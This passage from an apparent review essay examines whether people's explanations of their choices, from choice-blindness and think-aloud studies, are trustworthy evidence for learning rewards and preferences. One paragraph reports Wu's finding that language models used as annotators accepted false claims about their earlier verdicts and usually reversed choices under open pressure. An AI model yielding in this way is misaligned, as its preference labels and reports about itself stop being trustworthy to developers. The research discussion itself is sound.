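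Under the noisily rational model, odds of four to one mean that the rightmost pair was worth about 1.4 more than the leftmost. An IRL algorithm that included position as a feature would find this preference. A system that relied on the shoppers' explanations would look for a difference between the stockings themselves, which were identical.

Other studies had similar results. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students talked about the brand's fame or their mother's laundry and almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall them. In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his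 accent irritating and said it had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the accent irritating. A learning system that treated their explanations as true would give the accent a negative weight.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that when people don't observe the causes of their choices, they explain them using common beliefs about why people do things. They cited experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants denied that the others had influenced them, and people who had only read about the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. On this view, the walker who says "because it's quiet" may know no more about their own motive than a neighbour would.

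The studies can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They add that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' explanations. Most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and many that they expected to fail did work.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds to the usual reading of the stockings study. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which introspection might reveal, with the psychological causes of that process, which introspection was never supposed to reveal. The objection fits the distinction between reasons and mere causes. Position may have affected the shoppers without their counting it in favour of a pair, just as the direction of the front gate affects the walker. If so, they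 didn't leave out a motivating reason by not mentioning it. The objection does less to defend the reasons they did give, because identical stockings cannot differ in quality.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stockings study shows that shoppers as a group misreported their reasons, but it can't identify which shoppers did, since some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some of the 15 trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. On three others, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen and asked the same question.

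People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time to look at pairs with little resemblance noticed no more than 27%. Counting what people said in interviews afterwards raised the overall figure to at most 26%. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. They also described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have spotted the swaps.

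Some of the reasons people gave fitted only the substituted photograph, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others fitted only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, this casts doubt even on explanations of genuine choices.

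That goes further than the evidence, because someone who usually reports their reasons correctly might still invent a fluent explanation when handed the wrong photograph. The comparison does show that a listener can't pick out the false explanations by how confident or detailed they are, so a learning system can't use those qualities to decide which reasons to trust.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. They said no research programme was doing so at the time. Choice blindness also provides a direct test of whether explanations are evidence about a reward. If people's explanations depend only on the option they believe they chose, the explanations add nothing to the record of the choice.

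Giving an explanation may also change the preference. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face experiment on a computer in Singapore with 32 people, who reported 17% of the swaps at the time. Participants then rated every face. On average, they rated the face they had originally chosen above the one they had rejected by 0.68 standard deviations if they had only chosen, 0.91 if they had also explained the choice, and 0.38 if they had explained a swapped choice. About two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58. Only 25 people completed both sets of ratings, but the result suggests that asking for a reason can briefly alter the preference an observer is trying to measure.

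### Swapped answers in chatbot comparisons

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the same trick to the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

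In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the rejected answer, that Lucifer is itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. Wu used language models to sort all 200 justifications by which answer their content came from, and the results were checked by hand.

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
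|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Points found in the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Points found in the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% figure therefore makes the justifications look worse than they were. Among the 111 justifications that gave specific points without objecting, 62% drew on the original answer even though the other one was on the screen, so they still carried information about what the person had chosen. That doesn't prove people gave their real reasons, because someone can remember a point from an answer without having chosen the answer for that point. The general praise doesn't help a learning system, whichever answer it refers to.

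The swap came after participants had clicked on their choice, so it could corrupt their justification but not the recorded preference. Wu nevertheless treats the results as a sign that the preferences are unstable too. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is better evidence of instability, although people with different but stable preferences can also disagree.

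Developers could replace human annotators with language models, so Wu tested 15 of them, all older than today's leading models. After each model had compared two answers, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the one it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. They could detect the error by rereading the earlier conversation. When that conversation contained their verdict without their reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four models, from 1.5% to 52% in DeepSeek-R1. Open pressure worked far more often. When Wu said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

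Wu also reversed some of the preference labels in a large public dataset and trained reward models on the result. The average gap in reward between better and worse answers halved with 16% of the labels reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy fell much less, by only 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model with 10% of the labels reversed.

If an error reversed a sixth of the entries in the walker's record, the park's share would fall from 88% to 75%, and the inferred difference in reward would fall from 2 to 1.1. The park would still rank first, so a test based only on which route ranks higher would not detect the error. Reversals did much more harm when Wu concentrated them on pairs of nearly equal quality. The language models were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak.

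### People who notice and say nothing

A person who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 32 participants reported a swap at the time and another 12 described the problem in a questionnaire afterwards, for a total of 75%. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but later described what had happened.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find people who notice a swap but don't mention it. In the first, 41 participants viewed 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the more beautiful one in each pair. The researchers swapped eight of the choices for the rejected photograph, and participants looked at each result for five seconds before explaining the choice. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that some choices had been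 swapped and asked them to pick out those pairs from a sheet showing all 30. The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of faces and had 23 participants.

| Experiment | Swaps | Reported at the time | Reported then or identified later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 354 | 13% | At most 26% |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 328 | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 184 | 60% | 72% |

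With the colour photographs, people later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had clearly let pass, or 83%. On average, each person wrongly picked fewer than one of the 22 genuine pairs, so they weren't just guessing. With the faces, they identified only 20 of 68, or 29%, and made more false identifications.

An eye tracker recorded the size of participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils were wider on average after a swap than after a genuine choice, including when the person did not mention the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice swaps but don't report them.

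The photograph experiment supports this conclusion well, at least for students and other volunteers in a laboratory with an experimenter in the room. The face experiment supports it less well, because 48 unreported swaps remained unidentified. The participants may have forgotten those faces, as the researchers suggest, or never noticed the swaps. The pupil data don't show which. The researchers had usable recordings from the first experiment for only 16 trials, from 11 people, in which the person neither reported nor identified the swap. They found no clear difference between these trials and genuine choices, but acknowledge that such a small sample could easily miss one.

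The results also don't show that silence explains the original 13%. Grassi and colleagues' participants reported more than half of the swaps aloud, so their experiment was much less deceptive than a card trick. But part of the gap between that rate and Wu's 9% arises because Grassi and colleagues counted a swap as reported if the explanation clearly referred to the original picture, while Wu required an explicit objection. Wu's rate would have been 44% if all 69 justifications based on the original answer had counted.

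Ten people in the photograph experiment never reported a swap aloud, but all ten later said they had noticed. Nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They knew which picture they had chosen and justified the other one anyway. They were being insincere rather than confabulating, but a system that recorded their words would learn just as little about the original choice. They may have known their reasons, but they answered the question the experimenter seemed to be asking.

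### Reported weights after 100 choices

A swap can't show how accurately a person would have explained a genuine choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested that accuracy without deceiving anyone. Each participant made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Each study recruited 300 people, of whom about 240 remained after exclusions.

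The researchers then asked how much each attribute had mattered, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". They also fitted models to each person's choices to infer the weights that best explained them. This is the weighted-feature version of IRL, with one reward function for each person. They varied the homes' attributes between choices so that the models could estimate a separate weight for each attribute.

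The main measure is the correlation between a person's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Average correlation with the fitted weights | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
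| Each person's three most important attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Paid observers of the same choices | About 0.63 | Not tested | About 0.32 |

About half of the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, seem to have decided by a single attribute. They could score a perfect 1 just by naming it, but the correlations hardly fell when the researchers excluded them, so they don't explain most of the accuracy. The accuracy also didn't come only from people knowing what they had ignored, because the correlations still averaged 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51 when the researchers dropped every attribute that a person had rated near zero.

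The figure for films may be lower partly because real films with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too. That would make it harder to estimate separate weights for the two, even if people reported their weights perfectly.

These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

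### What the observers could not see

If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people explain themselves as an outsider would, an outsider with the same evidence should report a participant's weights as accurately as the participant does. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all 100 of one participant's choices and asked them to report that participant's weights. They paid the observers, but not the original participants, more for accurate answers.

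The observers did fairly well with homes and poorly with films. For homes, the participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. So the participants knew something about their choices that wasn't visible in the choices themselves or part of common beliefs about what people like.

Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably comes from introspection, but admit that other explanations are possible. A participant may already know that they hate small homes from having lived in one, and infer from that how much weight they give to size. The researchers found some evidence against this, since people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate. For a learning system, the source matters less than the accuracy, because a correct report that someone cares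 about quiet is equally useful whether they inferred it or observed it directly.

People were worse at reporting how they had turned the weights into a decision. Only 40% seem to have added up all the attributes in proportion to their weights. The others used one or more of three shortcuts: deciding by a single attribute, giving every attribute they considered the same weight, or counting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. With the third shortcut, a 2,000-square-foot home has the same advantage over a 1,600-square-foot home as over a 1,990-square-foot one.

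Participants read a description of each short cut and said how well it matched what they had done. Only 35% and 36% in the two home studies, and 47% in the film study, identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. People who had made the choices did slightly better than observers. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, people seem to know their reward function better than their planner. That finding depends on assumptions about planners, because the researchers fitted only the weighted sum and combinations of the short cuts. They also assumed that people kept the same weights and method throughout, and that the value of one attribute didn't depend on another.

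The accuracy of people's reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Reasoning ability, attention, experience and questionnaires about self-reflection all failed to predict it reliably. An observer therefore can't identify trustworthy speakers by asking people how well they know themselves. Comparing a person's reports with some of their choices would be a better check.

### Parents choosing schools

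*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used a similar method and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools described by attributes such as graduation rate, test results and parents' ratings. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.52 in a general online sample and 0.54 among parents of teenagers. In two further studies, with different attributes and an overall school grade, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.47.

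Cash and Oppenheimer compare these figures with earlier research, in which correlations between weights measured in different ways were usually between 0.40 and 0.70. Parents choosing schools were therefore about as accurate as people in other studies, even though the subject matters to them and they had presumably thought about it. Morris and colleagues' film result is also in this range, while their home results are above it.

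Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to the weights that participants had stated, and even they reached only 0.77 to 0.79 in the first three studies. The human figures are roughly two-thirds of that. The simulation also left out the careless choices that real people make. With only 14 choices per person, a few of these could noticeably change the inferred weights, so the highest figure real people could reach is probably lower.

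The two papers also calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues compared the nine weights within each person, which tests whether people know which attributes mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with each other on one attribute at a time, which tests whether those who gave graduation rates more weight than others did also reported doing so. If everyone gives graduation rates by far the most weight and parents' ratings the least, people who report this pattern will have a high correlation on the first measure, even if they don't know how their weights differ from other people's. The figures of 0.80 and 0.52 therefore aren't directly comparable.

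A more practical measure is whether the stated weights would lead to the same decisions as the weights inferred from people's choices. Cash and Oppenheimer found that the two sets of weights favoured different schools in 16% to 21% of choices. An assistant that relied on what people said would usually pick the same school as one that relied on what they did, but it would be wrong often enough to matter in a decision that a family makes once.

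Participants also understated the influence of the overall grade. It had an average weight of 12% to 17% in their choices, depending on the version of the study, but they reported only 6% to 12%. The researchers had invented the website that supplied the grade, so participants may have been reluctant to admit, or unable to tell, how much an unfamiliar source had influenced them.

### Why the answer depends on the task

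Morris and colleagues' participants could have reported their weights accurately and still been as unaware of some influences as the stocking shoppers were. The researchers randomised the order in which the two homes appeared on the screen, so any tendency to choose the home on the right would appear as noise in the models, and participants had no way to report it on the questionnaire. The high correlations show that people can rank the considerations on a list, but not that the list is complete.

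The tasks also differ in how much people cared which option they got. Shoppers had no reason to prefer one of several identical pairs of stockings, and many choices between strangers' faces are close. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a swap at the time if they had been confident in their choice. The homes differed substantially on every attribute, so people with strong preferences had something definite to remember. This is a problem for a learning system because explanations seem to be least reliable for close calls, where the choice itself also reveals little about the person's reasons.

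Someone comparing homes may know that size usually matters to them without knowing whether it decided a particular choice. Morris and colleagues tested people's knowledge of what usually matters to them, which an observer needs to predict future choices. To find out what drove a single choice, the observer would need evidence about that choice, perhaps from what the person said while making it.

Morris and colleagues also made accurate answers easier by telling people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing and by presenting every option as a table of attributes. They point out that an influence may be harder to notice when it isn't written down. They also expect people to be less accurate, or less candid, about choices that could reveal a social bias.

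Most importantly for natural-language explanations, the accurate answers were ratings of attributes that the researchers had listed. Rating nine attributes makes a person consider each of them, whereas someone answering "why?" can stop after the first that comes to mind. Someone might say "I went for the biggest place" and then, when asked to rate traffic on a form, correctly report that it mattered too. Peng and colleagues' program treats unmentioned features as irrelevant to the choice, so it would wrongly dismiss traffic if given the sentence, but not if given the completed form. Morris and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen before showing them any of the scales, but their paper doesn't analyse the answers. Comparing those descriptions with the fitted weights would show how much of the accuracy remains when people have to think of the reasons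 themselves.

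## Reasoning spoken aloud while choosing

People usually explain a choice after making it. In the think-aloud method, psychologists instead ask people to say whatever they are thinking while they choose, without trying to explain it. On the way out of the front door, the walker might say "quarter to nine... they're drilling again... park, then". Those words can't be a defence of the choice unless the walker had settled on the park before starting to speak.

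### What people can report as they think

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to remember partial results, such as 7 × 45 = 315, and can say them aloud, but someone adding 3 and 4 just recalls the answer and has no steps to report. Long practice also removes steps from attention, so a walker who has made the same trip for years may have little to say about it.

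Items soon leave short-term memory. If a researcher asks about them later, people have to search long-term memory, and many will find it easier to work out a plausible answer instead. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. In many of those studies, the researchers waited a long time before asking, or asked about something the participants had never had in mind, such as why they behaved differently from people in another group. But thinking aloud would not have solved the problem of the stockings, because shoppers who never noticed that they favoured the right-hand pair wouldn't have mentioned it while choosing.

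What people say as they work seems to match what they do. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule on each trial and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that speech during a decision generally revealed more of its steps than a report given afterwards.

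Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's spoken thoughts is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. Peng and colleagues' program makes the inference he warned against, because it treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant to a choice.

### Whether talking changes the choice

Ericsson and Simon predicted that putting current thoughts into words might slow people down but wouldn't change how they think. Asking for reasons can change it, because people may have to come up with something they would not otherwise have considered. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, people who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. An observer who wants to know how the walker normally chooses therefore shouldn't ask for a reason at each turn.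 But people thinking aloud seldom mention their motives or reasons unless the instructions ask for them.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the prediction with 24 students and four tasks.

| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff | Up 20 points | 22% longer |
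| Add three three-digit numbers mentally | Down 14 points | 7% longer (not significant) |
| Solve anagrams | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Complete visual patterns | No significant change | 7% longer (not significant) |

According to the theory, talking aloud shouldn't have affected performance on the gambles, because amounts and probabilities are easy to put into words. Russo and colleagues suggest that people may have taken more care because someone would hear their mistakes. Each comparison involved only six people who talked and six who didn't, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But their advice to include a silent comparison group is sensible, particularly when inferring rewards. If talking raised someone's accuracy from 70% to 90%, the difference in reward inferred with the noisily rational model would be 2.6 times as large, even though the person wanted the same things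 as before.

### Hundreds of people solving puzzles aloud

Early think-aloud studies often had few participants because researchers had to transcribe and classify the speech by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps. They recruited 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work silently while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems, and a voice detector prompted those thinking aloud if they fell silent.

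Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the steps the person had tried. For the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, the graph might show someone multiplying 4 by 6, finding 1 and 3 left over, and going back to the start. Software checked the graphs for errors, such as wrong arithmetic, and had the model correct them up to five times.

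Two of the researchers also coded 50 transcripts. Their codes matched each other's more closely than those of any of the seven language models they tried, though the best models came fairly close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model much weaker than today's, coded all 4,947 usable trials in under two hours for $74, which would have taken 816 hours at the researchers' pace. Almost a fifth of the original 6,400 trials were unusable because the person had said nothing relevant, despite the prompts.

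The answers alone showed that people solved 59% of the problems that didn't require division and only 20% of those that did. For example, the only way to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6 is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Of the people who failed a division problem, 47% never tried dividing aloud, which suggests that some failed because they didn't think of it. Some of them may have considered division silently, but this explanation is more specific than the scores alone could provide.

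Speech like this could also help an observer guess which options a person was considering. An observer who thinks a player considered every possible step will interpret the missing division as an error or a dislike of dividing. If the walker never mentions the new quiet path while choosing a route, they may not know it is there.

Talking had only a small effect on performance. People who thought aloud solved 49% of problems, compared with 53% for silent players on the same problems, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They took about 125 seconds per problem, and silent players took about 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking didn't change how people approached them. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. Russo and colleagues' result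 with gambles may be an exception, or it may be due to chance in a small sample.

### Decision models built from choices and speech

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) asked in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* whether speech could help a computer work out how a person makes decisions. Their 72 participants thought aloud before making each of 19 choices between risky options, which were based on a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

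For each participant, a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, wrote short programs that take in two options and predict the choice. It saw the best program so far and tried to improve on it. In one condition it worked from the person's choices alone, and in the other it also had their speech. In both, the researchers kept ten of the 19 trials out of the prompt and used them to score the programs. They ran each search ten times and kept the best result. The score was the Bayesian information criterion, usually written as

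$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the program, $n$ is the number of choices, and $L$ is the probability the program gave to the choices the person made. A lower score is better, so a program has to predict well without too many parameters.

Speech improved the average score (p = 0.001), but it helped only 43 of the 72 people (59.7%). If speech made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. Large improvements for some people therefore seem to account for much of the increase in the average.

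The researchers then sorted the programs by structure and found three main types. The simple examples below illustrate each type, using a choice between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $120.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit comparator | Works directly from the difference between the options' values | 0.5 × 120 − 50 = 10, so prefer the gamble |
| Integrated utility | Transforms and combines the amounts and probabilities within each option, then compares the results | √50 = 7.1 beats 0.5 × √120 = 5.5, so prefer the certain $50 |
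| Rule-based operator | Applies a condition before combining the information | One option could pay nothing, so prefer the other |

For 50 of the 72 people (69.4%), the best program found with speech was of a different type from the best one found without it. The most common change was from explicit comparator to integrated utility, which occurred for 57% of the people whose best program without speech was a comparator. Xie and colleagues conclude that speech lets researchers identify "mechanisms that are not recoverable from behavior alone".

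### Whether the speech identified a mechanism

That conclusion is too strong, because the speech only helped the language model generate programs, which the researchers then judged by how well they predicted choices. If the programs found with and without speech predict different choices, enough choices could show which is better, and the speech only made the better one easier to find. (A stronger language model might have found it without the speech.) If the two programs predict the same choices, the score can't show which is right. To distinguish between them, the researchers would have needed to score the programs on how well they explained the speech too.

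The change of type may also be partly due to chance. Language models can write different programs each time they run, and the paper doesn't report how often two sets of searches on the same choices, both without speech, would end with different types. If the three types were equally common and speech had no connection with which one a search found, 67% of people would change type by chance, close to the observed 69.4%. The actual chance rate depends on how common each type was, and the drift towards integrated utility suggests that speech had some systematic effect. But the general style of spoken language could cause that effect by prompting the model to write a certain kind of program. Giving the model someone else's transcript would test this.

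*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) shows how much the results of such searches can vary between runs. In one version of its planning task, five runs of the same search scored between 229 and 249. That 20-point range is wider than the gap of about 15 between their average and the best conventional model. Scores varied less in other versions. Kwon and colleagues criticise GeCCo, the search method that Xie and colleagues used, for relying mainly on fit. A program can fit well by using outcomes that the person couldn't yet have known, so Kwon and colleagues' system rejects any program that does this.

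An accurate and reasonable model of people's choices can still describe the wrong process. In *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, Cokely and Kelley (2009) had 80 students make 40 choices between certain and risky amounts and report their thoughts immediately after each one. The rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value (the amount multiplied by its probability) predicted 72% of a typical student's choices, but only about 5% of the students consistently reported calculating it. Most mentioned simpler considerations, such as a probability being low or a prize being large, and those who mentioned more of them made more choices that matched expected value. The students weren't just leaving the arithmetic out of their reports, because in a pilot study most participants couldn't calculate expected values when told to, though many still made choices that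 agreed with them.

Cokely and Kelley used the verbal reports as evidence separate from the choices, so the reports could count against a model that the choices supported. They collected each report just after the choice because speech during the choice had often revealed little in pilot studies. Ericsson and Simon preferred speech during a task, but this evidently doesn't suit every task.

Speech can also predict a choice because the speaker has announced it. When someone says "I'll take the sure thing", a language model can repeat the choice without learning anything about how they reached it. The 72 participants appear to be the same undergraduates as in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Xie, Xiong and Wilson, 2024), where GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of choices when it read what the person had said just before choosing, and 51.1% without the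 speech. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar advantage over standard models with 44,038 transcripts. The 2026 study kept the scored trials out of the prompt, so the model could not simply repeat an announced choice. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper reports a silent comparison group, although Russo and colleagues' results suggest that talking may affect choices between gambles.

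Researchers can test mechanism better when they already know which strategy people are using. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* describes two experiments in which people chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Language models used what each person said to rate whether they were evaluating one whole option at a time or comparing the options one attribute at a time. When the researchers instructed people how to choose, the ratings changed accordingly. People may have echoed the instructions in their speech, but the instructions still gave the researchers a way to check the ratings that didn't depend on fitting choices.

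### From mechanisms to reasons

A decision mechanism is how a person gets from reasons to a choice, which makes it part of the planner. One walker might add up scores for quiet and speed, while another rules out noisy routes and then takes the fastest. Their mechanisms differ, but both may choose the park because it's quiet. A third walker who adds up scores for shade and speed has the first walker's mechanism but a different reason. So knowing which of Xie and colleagues' three types fits a person wouldn't reveal why they made their choice.

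Speech during a choice could still help to infer a reward. Since the words $u$ come before the choice $c$, a natural way to write the inference is

$$P(R \mid u, c) \propto P(R) \times P(u \mid R) \times P(c \mid R, u)$$

Reasoning aloud while choosing can change what people choose, and the model of the speaker can allow for this. For explanations given afterwards, the model instead had to allow for the choice affecting what people said.

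Some of the most useful remarks may be about beliefs. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person walks to a café that is closed. If the person had said "I hope it's still open", nobody would have concluded that they made the trip because they like walking.

Speech could also reveal which properties are salient, and so help to separate the two explanations of the church-bell mornings. Suppose a walker who always thinks about the time mentions it on 40% of mornings without the bell, and one who thinks about it only when the bell rings mentions it on 5% of them. If the observer hears no mention of the time on one such morning, the probability that the bell changes the walker's attention rises from 0.5 to 0.61. After five such mornings it is 0.91, provided that each morning's silence is independent evidence. The silences would not be independent if the walker rarely talks, so the observer needs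 to know how much the person normally says.

However, people can notice something without choosing because of it. The walker may remark on the shade every morning but still go through the park because it is quiet. The observer could check by seeing which route they take on overcast days, when shade makes little difference.

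## Reasons written by language models

Most records of people's choices include no explanation from the people who made them, and collecting explanations takes effort. Many current systems therefore have a language model look at a choice and guess the reason. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of chatbot answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI verdicts that they treat as human preferences. For each verdict, GPT-4o picked the feature that had probably led to it in each of five categories, such as clarity or conciseness in the category of style. A chatbot trained with the help of these guesses did better on standard benchmarks, but the method doesn't check whether the guesses are right.

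*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained with outcome-based rewards to write out reasoning that explains people's choices between risky options. The models predicted choices well, but accurate prediction also doesn't show that a stated reason is correct. An explanation that wrongly says the walker likes shade would predict the walker's choices well too.

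### Simulated thoughts are too tidy

A guessed reason may also be a different kind of thought from the person's own. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with remarks that GPT-4.1, now an old model, wrote in their place. The model received the student's previous remark and had to write the next one as a novice would. Where a student said only "Let's get the second hint", the model wrote out the whole solution method.

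The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what had come before. Giving it more context, such as the problem and the tutor's feedback, doubled that gap in coherence. The model also estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right. The students succeeded on 36% of steps, while the model's average estimate was 69%, or 83% with the extra context. Its estimates hardly changed when the researchers repeated the predictions, so a model's consistency doesn't show that it is right.

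The study covers ten students, one subject and very simple prompts. Training on real think-aloud speech might help. But if the same tendency affects guesses about preferences, the guessed reasons will be too complete. About half of the people in Morris and colleagues' studies of choices between homes seem to have decided by a single attribute. If one of them had looked only at size, a language model asked to explain the choice could easily write a sensible paragraph about size, light and traffic.

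### Guesses that people can edit

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the guesses. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State, probably because the student wanted small classes, but possibly because Brown comes first in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard reward model favors either explanation.

Their system begins by listing plausible reasons for a whole domain, such as films, before it has any information about a particular person. It selects pairs of options, some alike and some very different, and a language model writes reasons for choosing each side. For the walker's two routes, these might be "it's quiet", "there's shade" and "it's quicker". The model then groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and describes both ends of each. One dimension for films is "emotional depth", which runs from *Meet the Spartans*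 to *The Color Purple*.

The language model then judges which option in a pair has more of each quality, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgments into scores. A second language model converts each option's description into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. For each quality, a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches the scores. The system can then use these directions to score any option on every quality.

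Only now does a person start choosing. After each choice, the screen shows the three dimensions on which the options differed most, and what the choice suggests about the person's taste for each. In one version of the experiment people kept or removed each inference, and in another they could move it along a scale from "skip" to "love". The system averages these edits into a set of weights $\bar\theta$ and finds the weights θ that minimise

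$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit to the choices, the second favours small weights, and the third pulls the weights towards the person's edits. Suppose the walker keeps "likes quiet" and removes "likes shade", and these edits correspond to weights of 3 and 0. The choices require the two weights to add up to about 4. If λ and μ are both small, and λ is much smaller than μ, the fitted weights are about 3.5 and 0.5, the pair closest to the edits with that sum. Without the edits, they would be about 2 and 2. The edits therefore raise the predicted chance that the walker takes the quiet, unshaded path over the street from 0.50 to 0.82.

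A language model supplies the list of dimensions, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The list sensibly leaves out the alphabet, but it would also have left out position on the table, which influenced the shoppers' choice of stockings.

### Whether editing helped

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how accurately the fitted weights predicted choices left out of the fit. The table gives the differences in accuracy in percentage points.

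| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, against ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences, against no editing | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Re-rating inferences, against no editing | +2.3 | +2.6 |

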